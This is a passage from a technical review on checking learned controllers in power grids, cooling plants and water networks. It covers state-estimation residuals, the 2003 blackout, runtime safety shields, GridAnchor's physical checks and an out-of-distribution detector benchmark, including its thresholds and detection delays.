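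An earlier version does have such a test in simulation. In *Improved Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control of Time-Varying Systems*, Saxena, Williams and colleagues (2025) switched controllers when the beam's average radius reached 70% of the pipe's radius. They moved one magnet while the strengths of two magnets swung up and down. The learned controller's reward alone stayed near 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, until the magnet had moved about 100 mm, then fell as the shift approached 150 mm and the swings grew. With the fallback, the reward stayed above 0.6.

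A novelty alarm could in principle switch before the beam widens. But the 2026 novelty distances stand out clearly only when the magnet has moved a long way in its one-meter range, and the earlier controller was already failing at 150 mm. If the novelty distance crosses the alarm threshold only after 150 mm, the simple check on beam size would warn earlier.

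## Physical models as independent checks on a learned controller

Zhang's fallback optimizer needed an accurate model of the network. Engineers can also use such a model while a learned controller keeps running. The laws of electricity and heat hold even in conditions missing from the training records, on which ensembles and novelty detectors depend. Grid operators have long used these laws to check their meters, a method called state estimation. Some newer designs also use these laws to check each of the controller's actions before it reaches the plant.

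### Fitting meter readings to the grid's equations

In state estimation, the state of a grid is the size and phase angle of the voltage at every bus, which together determine the flow on every line. Schweppe and Wildes (1970), in *Power System Static-State Estimation, Part I*, described a program that estimates the state from redundant readings, meaning more readings than the calculation strictly needs. The program looks for the state x that minimizes

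J(x) = sum over all meters of (z − h(x))² / σ²

Here z is a meter's reading, h(x) is the reading that the network equations predict for state x, and σ is the standard deviation of the meter's ordinary error. The difference z − h(x) is the residual. Dividing by σ² gives accurate meters more weight. Kekatos shows in a lecture at Purdue University that if the errors follow a bell curve, the program's answer is the state that makes the readings most likely.

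For example, a junction with one line in and two lines out might have meters that read 100 units in, and 60 and 30 out. The flows should balance, but 10 units are missing. Each meter's error has a standard deviation of 2, so the standard deviation of the balance is √(2² + 2² + 2²) = 3.5, and the mismatch is about 2.9 standard deviations. Working meters would produce a mismatch this large only about 0.4% of the time.

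The least-squares fit spreads the mismatch evenly, giving flows of 96.7 in and 63.3 and 33.3 out. Each residual is 3.3 units in size, so J = 3 × (3.33/2)² = 8.3. The chi-squared test compares J with the values that ordinary meter errors would produce. Those values depend on the degrees of freedom, which are the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. The junction has three readings and two unknowns, because the two outflows determine the inflow, so it has one degree of freedom. If the meters and the model are right, J exceeds 6.6 only 1% of the time, so 8.3 triggers an alarm at the 1% level.

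In a large grid, one bad meter can go undetected in the total, J. *Lecture 18* (Overbye, 2019) gives the average of J as the number of degrees of freedom, K, and its standard deviation as √(2K). With 1,000 degrees of freedom, J averages 1,000 and typically varies by about 45, so an extra 8 from one bad meter would go unnoticed.

### Bad meters and missing lines

Programs therefore also divide each residual by its own standard deviation and check it separately. *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) gives a threshold of 3 for this normalized residual. At the junction, all three normalized residuals are 2.9 in size. The readings show that something is wrong, but the problem can't be located because no meter's residual reaches the threshold or stands out from the others.

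A second meter on the first outgoing line helps. The table shows the absolute normalized residuals for two faults. In one, the first meter on that line reads 10 units too low. In the other, every meter is right, but the model lacks a third outgoing line that carries 10 units.

| Meter | Reading, faulty meter | Normalized residual | Reading, missing line | Normalized residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
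| Inflow | 100 | 1.6 | 100 | 3.2 |
| First line, meter 1 | 60 | 3.9 | 60 | 1.3 |
| First line, meter 2 | 70 | 2.6 | 60 | 1.3 |
| Second line | 30 | 1.6 | 30 | 3.2 |

*Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) describes the usual procedure, which is to remove the meter with the largest normalized residual and refit the rest. This works for the faulty meter, because the other three readings then agree exactly. With the missing line, two working meters tie for the largest normalized residual. If the program removes the inflow meter, the remaining readings also agree exactly, and the alarm stops even though nobody has found the third line.

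*Bad data analysis for power system state estimation* (Handschin, Schweppe and colleagues, 1975) already covered errors in the assumed structure of the grid as well as bad meters. Overbye's list of causes also includes wrong line parameters, meters with reversed signs, and readings taken at slightly different times. Such errors can go unnoticed in many places. In 2015, the model used by MISO, which coordinates the grid in much of the American Midwest, had 54,433 buses and 228,673 circuit breakers. The estimator at PJM, a neighboring coordinator, runs every minute and solves well over 98% of the time, which still allows as many as 28 failed runs a day.

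### The unheeded lines of 14 August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from northern Ohio across much of the northeastern United States and Ontario. Almost four hours earlier, MISO's state estimator had detected an error in its model. The estimator was hand-written software that MISO considered still under development. The episode shows how a correct residual warning can be wasted. The times below are from the official report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*.

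| Eastern Daylight Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | The estimator's solution has an unacceptably large mismatch. A 230 kV line is out of service, but the model includes it. |
| 13:00 | An analyst corrects the model and gets a good solution. |
| 13:07 | The contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of further equipment, also runs. The analyst forgets to turn the automatic five-minute runs back on and goes to lunch. |
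| 14:02 | The Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio touches a tree and shuts off. The model still includes it. |
| About 14:40 | Staff discover that the automatic runs are off and restart them, but the estimator can't find a solution. |
| 15:09 | An engineer suspects the Stuart–Atlanta line. The operator replies, mistakenly, that it is in service. |
| About 15:29 | The operator calls PJM to check, and they establish that the line is out. |
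| 15:41 | The contingency analysis works again, started by hand. |
| 16:04 | Both programs are back in full automatic operation, about two minutes before the cascade begins. |

Both times, the mismatch pointed to a real error in the model. The analyst fixed the first error within 45 minutes but left the estimator switched off. The second took longer because the engineer spent about 20 minutes trying to fit the readings to a grid configuration that no longer existed.

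The Stuart–Atlanta line had no significant effect on flows around Cleveland and Akron, where the trouble was developing. It mattered because the contingency analysis starts from the estimator's solution, and the only good run had come before a large power plant near Cleveland shut down at 13:31. MISO therefore could not see that, after the shutdown, losing one more major line in the area would overload others.

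An earlier repair might not have prevented the blackout. FirstEnergy, the local utility, would still have had to act on the warning, and its own alarm software had failed shortly after 14:14. According to the task force, by about 15:46 only cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand could have averted the blackout, and it may already have been too late for that.

### A heat wave leaves no residual

A residual test detects broken sensors and wrong equations, but an unfamiliar state may involve neither. On the 42 °C day, the water still carries away heat in proportion to its flow and its rise in temperature, as it does on a mild day. The temperature and flow readings therefore fit the equations, and the residuals stay small even though the controller predicts more cooling than the chillers can deliver. The clogged valve does produce a large residual, because the flow no longer matches the valve's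 position.

Engineers could instead compare the controller's forecast with what happens next, as detectors built on learned dynamics models do, but they would see a discrepancy only after the controller had acted. To catch the mistake beforehand, a program has to simulate the proposed action with a physical model that includes the chillers' limit, as DCVerse does with its digital twin.

The simulation can't replace the residual test, because its predictions are accurate only if its model and starting point are. A simulation that assumes a clean valve would accept the command "half open" and predict three times the flow that the valve now passes. The residual test would show that the assumption is false. Operators should therefore trust the simulation only while the residuals are small. The drawback is that a single bad input can make the simulation unusable too, as at MISO, where one wrong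 line status also disabled the contingency analysis.

### A runtime shield for grid control

A runtime shield is a program that checks each of a controller's actions just before the action takes effect. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, built one for a simulated 14-bus grid. At each step, the learned controller either does nothing or disconnects one line. The shield simulates the result one step ahead and computes each line's loading, which is the line's flow divided by its limit. If any loading would exceed 0.98, the shield blocks the action and the controller does nothing.

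Malik also tested a hierarchical controller, in which a learned policy chooses from a preset list of safe line configurations and a second layer carries out the choice. Each run lasted at most 200 steps and ended early if the grid collapsed. The larger grid was new to every controller.

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Plain | 164 | 0.92 | Not given |
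| Normal operation | Plain, with shield | 188 | 0.89 | Not given |
| Forced line outage | Plain | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Forced line outage | Plain, with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Forced line outage | Hierarchical, with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid | Plain | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Larger grid | Safety filter alone | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Larger grid | Hierarchical, no filter | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
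| Larger grid | Hierarchical, with filter | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The shield helped a little in normal operation and tripled the plain controller's survival after an outage. But the average peak loading after an outage was still 1.14, well above the shield's limit. This is probably because the outage can overload the remaining lines, and doing nothing then leaves them overloaded. The shield vetoed about 15% of the plain controller's actions without being able to supply a better one. It also can't detect an action whose harm appears two or more steps later, a limitation Malik acknowledges.

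The hierarchical controller did best after an outage, but the shield vetoed only one of its actions in every four runs. The result therefore probably came mostly from the policy and its list of safe configurations. Malik didn't report how that controller performed without the shield after an outage.

Malik presents the test on the larger grid as evidence that the shielded design transfers without retraining, but the plain controller also survived all 200 steps, so the test was too easy to show that the shield was necessary. The grid's size is also unclear, because Malik gives it 118 buses in one place and 59 lines in another, and connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines.

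In all these tests, the same simulator represents the real grid and makes the shield's predictions. The shield's model of the lines is therefore correct by design, but a real operator could not be sure their model matched the grid.

### The cost of simulating every alternative

A shield that proposes a better action has to simulate many candidates. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) measured how long this takes on a grid with 36 substations and 66,978 possible actions. Simulating the candidates one step ahead took an average of 184 ms per decision, which is fast enough for a controller that acts every few minutes. Looking two actions ahead would take more than three hours, because the program would have to repeat the search after each possible first action.

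Dogoulis and Cordy trained a neural network to predict the highest line loading after each action. The network keeps the 512 most promising actions, and a learned policy picks one of them. This cut the decision time to 0.9 ms and achieved 94.6% of the reward of exhaustive search.

The network is faster than the physical simulation but provides a less independent check. It learned from simulated examples, so in an unfamiliar state it can underestimate the danger of an action just as the policy can overestimate its benefit. The violation classifier that Hussain and colleagues used has the same weakness. It would be safer to use the fast network to select the candidates and then run the physical simulation on the final choice.

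### Residuals between learned programs

In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) applied physical checks to a chain of three learned programs in a simulated rural grid with 97 buses. Every 15 minutes, one network forecasts the demand and renewable output at each bus, another estimates the voltages, and a small language model controls the batteries and sets how much wind and solar power to hold back. Each program uses the numbers from the others as if they were correct.

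The researchers inserted errors such as wrong units, swapped values and outdated data into these messages. In the worst unprotected case, a unit error in the language model's output pushed seven buses above the voltage limit. All the meters were working, and none of the programs reported an error.

GridAnchor compares the messages with the meter readings and with a simplified model of the grid. For example, the forecasts for all the buses should add up to roughly the power measured at the substation, after allowing for losses. A neural network raises alarms based on the differences. If an action still looks wrong after the program has corrected its inputs, GridAnchor replaces it with the nearest action that the grid model predicts will be safe.

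Bahi and Masrur compared this with recomputing the messages, using five forecasting networks, five estimating networks and five samples from the language model. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, which are higher when a detector catches more errors with fewer false alarms. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.04 on all the messages combined.

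| Message | Physical residuals | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.856 | 0.986 |
| Voltage estimates | 0.967 | 0.912 |
| Actions | 0.905 | 0.689 |
| All | 0.846 | 0.830 |

Physical residuals did better than recomputation on voltages and actions, which the grid's equations tie closely to the meter readings. Recomputation did better on forecasts, because the demand at a single bus barely affects those readings. When the researchers gave the recomputation method the minimum size of error that counted, its overall score rose to 0.874, though the test was too small to establish that it was better than GridAnchor.

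The high score for forecasts overstates how well recomputation would catch silent failure. The researchers created most of the test errors by altering a message after a program had produced it, and any healthy copy of the program would expose such a change. Recomputation caught only 19.4% of the forecasting network's own errors in demand, because the five copies tended to make the same ones. Physical residuals did hardly better, catching 26.9%.

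In a 16-day trial with the checks in control, GridAnchor kept every bus within its voltage limits, while the unprotected chain violated them in 0.07% of readings. With a conventional state-estimation test and the same repair step, violations occurred in only 0.0002% of readings, so GridAnchor's more elaborate detector added little. Correcting every action without a detector also prevented every violation, but it wasted 50 MWh of renewable energy, compared with 33 MWh for GridAnchor.

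### Water networks and buildings

Engineers can write residuals for almost any plant, but it takes a lot of expert time. Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, had a large language model write them for a benchmark water network and test them on a year of normal data. For example, a pump that is off should carry no flow, and a tank's level should change by inflow minus outflow. The finished detector is a fixed list of about twenty equations and no longer needs the language model.

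On seven simulated attacks, the best version scored an F1 of 0.878, compared with 0.504 for the best of six statistical and neural detectors. The difference was greatest when the attacker hid the damage behind plausible readings. In four such attacks, the alarm based on the equations stayed on for 82% to 99% of the time, while no other detector's alarm stayed on for more than 36%. The F1 score fell by 0.28 when the language model wrote the equations from textbook physics without testing them on data.

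Lin and Hua (2025) used a similar approach in *Physics-Informed Large Language Models for HVAC Anomaly Detection with Autonomous Rule Generation* to produce readable rules for detecting heating and ventilation faults. Both projects monitor equipment, but neither tests whether its rules would catch a learned controller's mistakes.

### When the check and the controller are wrong together

A physical check often uses the same sensors as the controller, as Zhang's optimizer does. If a wrong setting made every meter at the junction read 10% high, the measured flows would still balance and no residual would appear. The simulation would then start from an incorrect state.

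Bahi and Masrur's repair step leaves a safety margin below the voltage limit. They first calculated the margin from voltage estimates without inserted errors, but it covered only 33.2% of the actual errors in the steps that needed repair. In the test runs, the typical error was 0.27% of normal voltage. The grid model contributed only about 0.005%, and almost all the rest came from the voltage estimate that the repair started from. A margin nearly four times as wide covered 95.6% of the errors in those runs, but only 84% when a forecast or voltage estimate contained an inserted error.

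A check that uses separate data can also miss false inputs to the controller. In one of the water attacks, the attacker falsified a tank level on its way to the pump controller, while the monitoring system still received a normal-looking value. The check based on the equations raised the alarm for only 19% of the attack. A check therefore needs the exact numbers the controller received, as well as other readings to compare them with.

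A message copied from an hour or a day earlier still satisfies the physical equations because it describes a real past state of the grid. GridAnchor scored only 0.224 on these out-of-date messages. A time stamp would catch many of them more simply than a physical model can.

The physical model and the controller can also share a wrong assumption about the equipment, especially if the controller was trained in the same simulator. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 involved no learned controller, but it shows how such an assumption could matter. Power plants disconnected one after another as the voltage rose. The Expert Panel's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the official European investigation, found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. A simulation that assumed the required settings could have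 predicted that a plant would stay connected when it would actually disconnect.

It is not known whether any simulation made this mistake. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note from an American research institute with funding from two Spanish power companies, notes that the reports don't document which tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed. It adds that such tools typically run every five or ten minutes, or after a particular event, and that operators can switch equipment faster than the results come back. On the day of the blackout, 24 seconds passed between the first major loss of generation and the separation of Spain's grid from those of France and Morocco.

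## Detection scores and detection delay in a test of eight detectors

A novelty detector can be built from records of normal operation alone, without the equations a physical check needs, but those records don't show how it will respond to a fault. Mittag and colleagues built OOD-RL-Bench, published in July 2026, to measure that response. They injected known faults into a simulated control task and recorded how well each detector separated faulty steps from normal ones and how long it took to raise an alarm.

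### The lander and its nine faults

The test used LunarLander, a standard task in which a small spacecraft must land gently. At each step the controller receives eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for rate of rotation, and two for whether each leg touches the ground. It then fires the left, main or right engine, or none. The researchers trained one network to do this well and froze it. Each run lasted up to 500 steps and the fault began at step 166, which left at most 334 steps for an alarm. They fitted every detector on 30 normal runs and tested it on 20 runs per fault.

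| Fault | What changes | Highest AUROC of any detector |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Random errors in every reading | 0.999 |
| Dropout | Readings randomly drop to zero | 0.998 |
| Shuffled readings | Some readings appear in the wrong order | 0.999 |
| Regime switch | All readings shift and vary more | 0.997 |
| Delayed observations | Readings arrive up to ten steps late | 0.697 |
| Stuck engine | The lander often repeats an old action | 0.919 |
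| Scaled motion | Every movement is larger than it should be | 0.927 |
| Altered main engine | Movements are larger only when the main engine fires | 0.636 |
| Gradual drift | Movements grow larger over 200 steps | 0.869 |

For the first five faults, the researchers altered the recording after the flight, so the controller had flown on correct readings. Those results show whether a detector responds to bad data, but not what happens when the controller also acts on it. The other four faults affected the flight itself.

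### How the detectors score a step

The Mahalanobis detector scores a state x by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the average normal state μ:

score = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ)

The matrix Σ holds the variances and covariances of the readings, and λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose temperature and computing load in the cooling plant have a correlation of 0.8. Without the correction, a day with both readings 1.5 standard deviations above average scores 2.5. A cold, busy day, with temperature 1.5 standard deviations below average and load 1.5 above, scores 22.5.

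For ensemble disagreement, M networks each predict the next state from the current state and action. The score is the average squared distance between the predictions and their mean:

score = (1/M) × sum of ‖prediction − mean prediction‖²

If three networks predict a water temperature of 19, 20 and 24 °C, the mean is 21 and the score is (4 + 1 + 9)/3 = 4.7. The formula doesn't use the temperature the water actually reaches.

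It does enter the score of PEDM, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model. Each PEDM network predicts a range of possible next states. The program draws samples from these ranges and keeps the smallest error:

score = smallest ‖actual next state − sampled prediction‖²

If the samples are 19, 20 and 24 °C and the water reaches 30 °C, the score is (30 − 24)² = 36. A clogged valve could cause such an error even if all the networks agreed.

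CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations over time:

new sum = max(0, old sum + e − ν − k)

Here e is the monitored quantity, ν is its normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. With ν = 1 and k = 0.2, a steady value of 1.5 adds 0.3 per step, so the running sum reaches a threshold of 3 after ten steps. A single spike of 2.5 adds only 1.3, and the sum then falls back to zero as e returns to normal.

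Of the remaining four detectors, the time-series detector computes statistics such as averages and variances over the last few steps and compares them with their normal values. The autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal states, and its score is the error in the rebuilt state. Kernel density gives a state a higher score when fewer normal states lie nearby. Lyapunov divergence finds the stretch of normal flight most similar to the current flight and measures how quickly the current flight moves away from it.

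### The best ranking and the slowest alarm

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 | Mean delay, out of 334 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 37.8% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64.2% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74.3% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74.2% | 262 |
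| CUSUM | 0.495 | 80.6% | 146 |

PEDM was the best at ranking faulty steps above normal ones but the slowest to raise an alarm. With scaled motion, it had an AUROC of 0.927 and a detection delay of 297 steps, compared with 0.899 and 27 steps for the time-series detector. A run without any alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

The threshold rule explains the discrepancy. For most detectors, Mittag and colleagues set the threshold at a high percentile of the normal scores. For PEDM, they used the highest score in a separate set of normal steps. Suppose PEDM's normal errors in that set lie between 1 and 3, except for one error of 40 when a leg hit the ground. Faulty steps that score 10 are then higher than almost every normal step, so the AUROC is close to 1, but none of them sets off the alarm because the threshold is 40. Adding more normal steps to the set can't lower the threshold, because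 the highest score would still be at least 40.

In November the same researchers tested 15 detectors, nearly all with the threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reports a mean delay of 12.5 steps for PEDM. This figure isn't directly comparable with July's, since the new test averaged over six simulated tasks and only four of the faults. But in July PEDM's mean delay was at least 115 steps for every fault, so the new threshold probably accounts for most of the improvement.

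The lower threshold also sets off an alarm on about 5% of normal steps, which makes the delays look shorter than they are. An alarm that went off at random on 5% of steps would go off after only about 20 steps on average, without detecting anything. In practice, false alarms tend to come in clusters with long gaps between them, which may be why CUSUM took 182 steps at the same false alarm rate.

Some of the quick alarms in July were probably due to this kind of luck. With delayed observations, the time-series detector raised an alarm after 73 steps on average, although its AUROC of 0.533 was barely above chance. Testers could measure the effect of luck by recording how soon each detector raises an alarm after step 166 of a run without a fault.

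### Late readings and a single altered action

Delayed observations, like the out-of-date messages that GridAnchor mostly missed, are hard to detect because each late reading describes a real, ordinary state. The readings are wrong only in relation to the action taken at that moment. PEDM, which takes the action into account, did best, but its FPR95 was still 84.6%. In the November study, the researchers could test this fault in only two of the six tasks, and no detector's AUROC exceeded 0.733 in either.

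With the altered main engine, even PEDM had an AUROC of only 0.636 and an FPR95 of 87.6%. The low AUROC is partly due to the test's labels, which mark every step after 166 as faulty, including those when the main engine is off. If the main engine fired on 30% of steps and the others looked normal, a detector that caught every altered movement would have an AUROC of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The score of 0.636 may understate how well PEDM detects the altered movements. An operator would still have had no warning, because PEDM's scores stayed below the alarm threshold in all 20 runs.

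The stuck engine shows a different weakness. The recording contains the action the controller commanded, not the one the engine carried out. Kernel density, which ignores actions, did best, with an AUROC of 0.919 and a mean delay of 45 steps. It responded to the unusual positions and speeds that the fault eventually caused, so this kind of detector gives a warning only after the fault has begun to push the system off course.

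### Small changes escape notice

Mittag and colleagues also varied the strength of the scaled-motion fault and measured how well PEDM detected it.

| Each movement multiplied by | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.608 | 69.5% |
| 1.30 | 0.714 | 56.4% |
| 1.60 | 0.826 | 39.7% |
| 1.90 | 0.882 | 28.7% |
| 2.20 | 0.927 | 17.0% |

The AUROC of 0.927 in the main results was therefore measured on a lander that moves more than twice as far as it should at every step. When movements are only 15% too large, catching 95% of the faulty steps means raising an alarm on more than two-thirds of the normal ones. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the changes made the landing worse, so some of the missed changes may have been harmless.

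Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues explain why learned detectors miss small changes in a water network. These detectors compare a deviation with the plant's total variation, which comes mostly from daily demand and pump switching. A physical residual isolates a relation that normally varies little, so the same deviation stands out.

The November study introduced a detector that does better on weak faults. Like PEDM, it compares predicted and actual movements, but it averages its scores over the last 20 steps. At the weakest of five fault levels, it had an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for PEDM. Even the weakest level was about a fifth of the strongest effect the researchers could produce, and the comparison left out the late readings and the altered engine. At the middle level, averaging raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the mean detection delay from about two steps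 to six.

### Scores that rise without a fault

A detector can appear to work just because its score rises during every run. If the score were the step number, for example, every step after 166 would score higher than every step before it, so comparing the two parts of a faulty run would give a perfect AUROC of 1. The same comparison on a run without a fault would also give 1.

Mittag and colleagues therefore use a matched-time comparison. They pair each faulty run with a normal run that has the same random seed, and compare step 300 of one with step 300 of the other. The step-number detector then gives both runs the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. All the AUROC and FPR95 figures above use this method.

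Lyapunov divergence's mean AUROC fell the most under this control, from 0.901 when comparing steps before and after the fault began to 0.539 with matched times. PEDM's fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. Even on runs with no fault, Lyapunov divergence scores separated early steps from late ones with an AUROC of 0.812. In the November study, eight of the 15 detectors separated early steps from late ones on normal runs.

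Engineers can easily make the same mistake with a real plant. If they test a detector on faults that all begin in the afternoon and compare its scores with those from the morning, they may only be measuring its response to warm afternoons.

A plant in operation has no fault-free copy to compare it with, but a detector can account for time by comparing each score with the normal scores for that moment. In the November study, comparing scores with the normal scores for each step, rather than with one normal average for the whole run, shortened the new detector's mean delay by 16 steps. A cooling plant could use normal scores for the same hour of the day and season.

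### Earlier detectors

*A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes an early detector, later known as MDX, that was applied to Atari video games. The detector averages the policy network's internal features for each action, then measures the Mahalanobis distance from a new state to the nearest average. Its alarm threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution and is correct only if the features follow a bell curve. The unfamiliar states included images from other games, which differ from the training data far more obviously than most plant faults would.

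Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, objected that tests like these mostly used errors unrelated from one step to the next. Dust on a camera lens causes similar errors in every image, so a detector that predicts one step ahead may miss them. Their detector, DEXTER, calculates 794 statistics for each reading over a window of recent steps. It then uses isolation forests, which split the data at random and rate a case as more unusual the fewer splits it takes to separate it from the rest. In their tests, DEXTER+C, a version that accumulates the scores with CUSUM, raised alarms sooner.

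The November study got the opposite result, with a mean delay of 132 steps for DEXTER+C and 46 for DEXTER. The threshold for DEXTER+C allowed an alarm in about 5% of normal runs, much stricter than allowing one on 5% of normal steps. DEXTER also needed 4 to 117 milliseconds per step, fast enough for a cooling plant but mostly too slow for a congestion controller that acts every 10 milliseconds. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaced the 794 statistics with the window's average and the similarity of the latest reading to the earlier ones. This cut the computing work about 600-fold and improved average accuracy by about five percentage points.

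### What a guarantee covers

The thresholds so far come from experience with normal data and don't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate. A method called conformal prediction can provide that guarantee. For example, it can compare a new score with 99 scores from normal steps. If the new score is also from a normal step and is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, it has a 5% chance of being one of the five highest. An alarm that goes off only for those five ranks therefore has a false-alarm rate of 5%, however good the detector is.

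This argument requires the new step to come from the same conditions as the other 99. A change of season breaks that assumption, and the similarity between neighboring steps in a control loop weakens it. More importantly, the guarantee limits false alarms but not misses, so a detector that gave every step a random score would satisfy it and miss 95% of faulty steps.

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) tried to limit how many unfamiliar transitions a detector misses. They trained five networks to reconstruct the next state from the current one, using only data from the training environment. They then sorted the networks' errors on further transitions from that environment, lowest first, and set the threshold a fraction δ of the way up the list. An alarm goes off if all five errors on a new transition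 reach the threshold. They state that this catches at least a fraction 1 − δ of unfamiliar transitions, or 95% if δ is 0.05.

With δ = 0.05, however, only 5% of normal errors lie below the threshold, so a single network would set off the alarm on about 95% of normal steps. Calibration on normal data establishes this rate only for normal operation. At least the same rate is guaranteed during faults only if faults produce errors at least as large as normal operation does. Delayed observations might violate this assumption, since a late reading can be as easy to reconstruct as a current one.

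Requiring all five networks to exceed the threshold reduces false alarms. If the errors were independent, false alarms would occur on 77% of normal steps. By the same reasoning, the requirement also reduces the share of faults that the method is guaranteed to catch. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and they leave improvement to later work.

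In tests where the lander's gravity, wind or engine commands changed, their detector had an AUROC of 0.762, compared with 0.648 for PEDM and 0.657 for DEXTER. But AUROC doesn't depend on any one threshold, so these results don't test the guarantee. A limit on misses that doesn't rest on such an assumption requires examples of harmful states, like those Zhang used to calibrate the power distribution controller.

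Even a detector that caught every unfamiliar state would miss some failures. Hodge and colleagues point out that a model can also be wrong in states that its training data cover, because training didn't fit them well. A novelty detector isn't designed to flag those states, because they aren't new.

### From a lander to a power grid

Grid2Op, a widely used simulator for grid control, offers test grids with 5 to 118 substations and a decision every five minutes, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). At that pace, delays of 49 and 272 steps would last about four hours and almost 23 hours. These delays are unlikely to carry over to power grids, though, because a grid fault may develop over far fewer or far more steps.

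The ranking of the detectors may not carry over either, since it changed between the six tasks in the November study. The time-series detector had an AUROC of 0.974 on a simulated walking humanoid but 0.698 on Acrobot, a two-part swinging arm. Kernel density's AUROC fell from 0.816 on the lander, which has eight readings, to 0.666 on the humanoid, which has 45. A grid with thousands of readings would probably be even harder.

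The lessons about thresholds and timing are more likely to apply to a grid. An overly strict threshold will delay alarms there too. Demand peaks in the evening, so a detector tested only on evening faults could do well merely by responding to that peak.

Most benchmarks built on infrastructure simulators test controllers instead of detectors. *RL2Grid* (2025), developed with transmission system operators, compares learned controllers on Grid2Op tasks. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) simulates a building with 25% more occupants, outdoor air 5 °C warmer and a less efficient filter. Carbon dioxide exceeded its limit more often than usual, but no more often than under an ideal reference controller. An alarm about unfamiliar conditions would have been correct, but switching controllers would hardly have helped. *Adversarial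 Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) does evaluate detectors on an industrial simulator and a real plant, with a limit on the number of alarms.

Researchers could build a grid version of the lander test from existing parts. OOD-RL-Bench accepts any simulator that records states, actions, rewards and the end of each run, and RL2Grid uses the same standard interface as the lander. They would still have to program the faults, such as a late meter reading or a line that carries less than its rating. The simulator could then run the same day's weather and demand with and without each fault, which would provide the fault-free run required for a matched-time comparison.

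## Whether an alarm leaves time to act

A detector with good scores can still produce mostly false alarms, because unfamiliar states are rare. Suppose a controller makes a decision every five minutes, or 8,640 in 30 days, and 12 of those fall in a single hour of unfamiliar states. A detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar states and has a 5% false-alarm rate will flag about 11 of the 12. It will also flag about 431 of the other 8,628, so only 2.6% of its alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.13%.

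Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false warnings. If false alarms were independent of one another, a rule that waits for three in a row would leave only about one false warning a month. In practice it would leave more, because false alarms tend to cluster. The rule would also delay every real warning by at least ten minutes.

The effect of false alarms depends on who or what responds to them. If an operator spends ten minutes on each of the 431 false alarms, that takes 72 hours a month. If each one switches the plant to its fallback controller for five minutes, the plant spends 36 hours a month on the fallback, and the only effect may be some extra electricity use.

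### The last moment when action still works

Even with a short detection delay, an alarm must also come while there is still time to act. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this for simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

While a robot worked, the program saved the complete state of the simulator and the controller every eight or ten steps. If the run failed, the researchers could restore any saved state and try again from there. They either let the controller continue, with small random changes to its movements, or first ran a fixed recovery routine in which the arm paused, let go of anything it held and pulled back. They repeated each attempt at least four times, and 16 times where the result was close.

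The recoverability horizon is the latest saved point in a run from which at least one available response has a 50% chance of success. In one failed run, the task was recoverable at step 48 but not at step 56. An alarm at step 60 would have come too late, however accurate the detector.

In one of the two main tests, a controller called OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 runs. Only 14 of these failures contained a moment from which continuing would probably have worked. Adding the recovery routine as a second option raised that number to 34 and moved the median horizon from step 44 to step 64, in runs of at most 220 steps. The horizon therefore depends on the available responses as well as on the state. The routine did worse than continuing when the researchers weakened the controller by adding noise to its movements. In that case, 50 of 51 failures were recoverable by continuing, but only 43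 by using the routine.

When the only option was to continue, every monitor tested raised its alarm after the horizon in more than half of the cases that had both an alarm and a horizon. This is because the chance to recover ends early in these tasks. With OpenVLA-OFT, an alarm at a random moment would also have come too late about 73% of the time.

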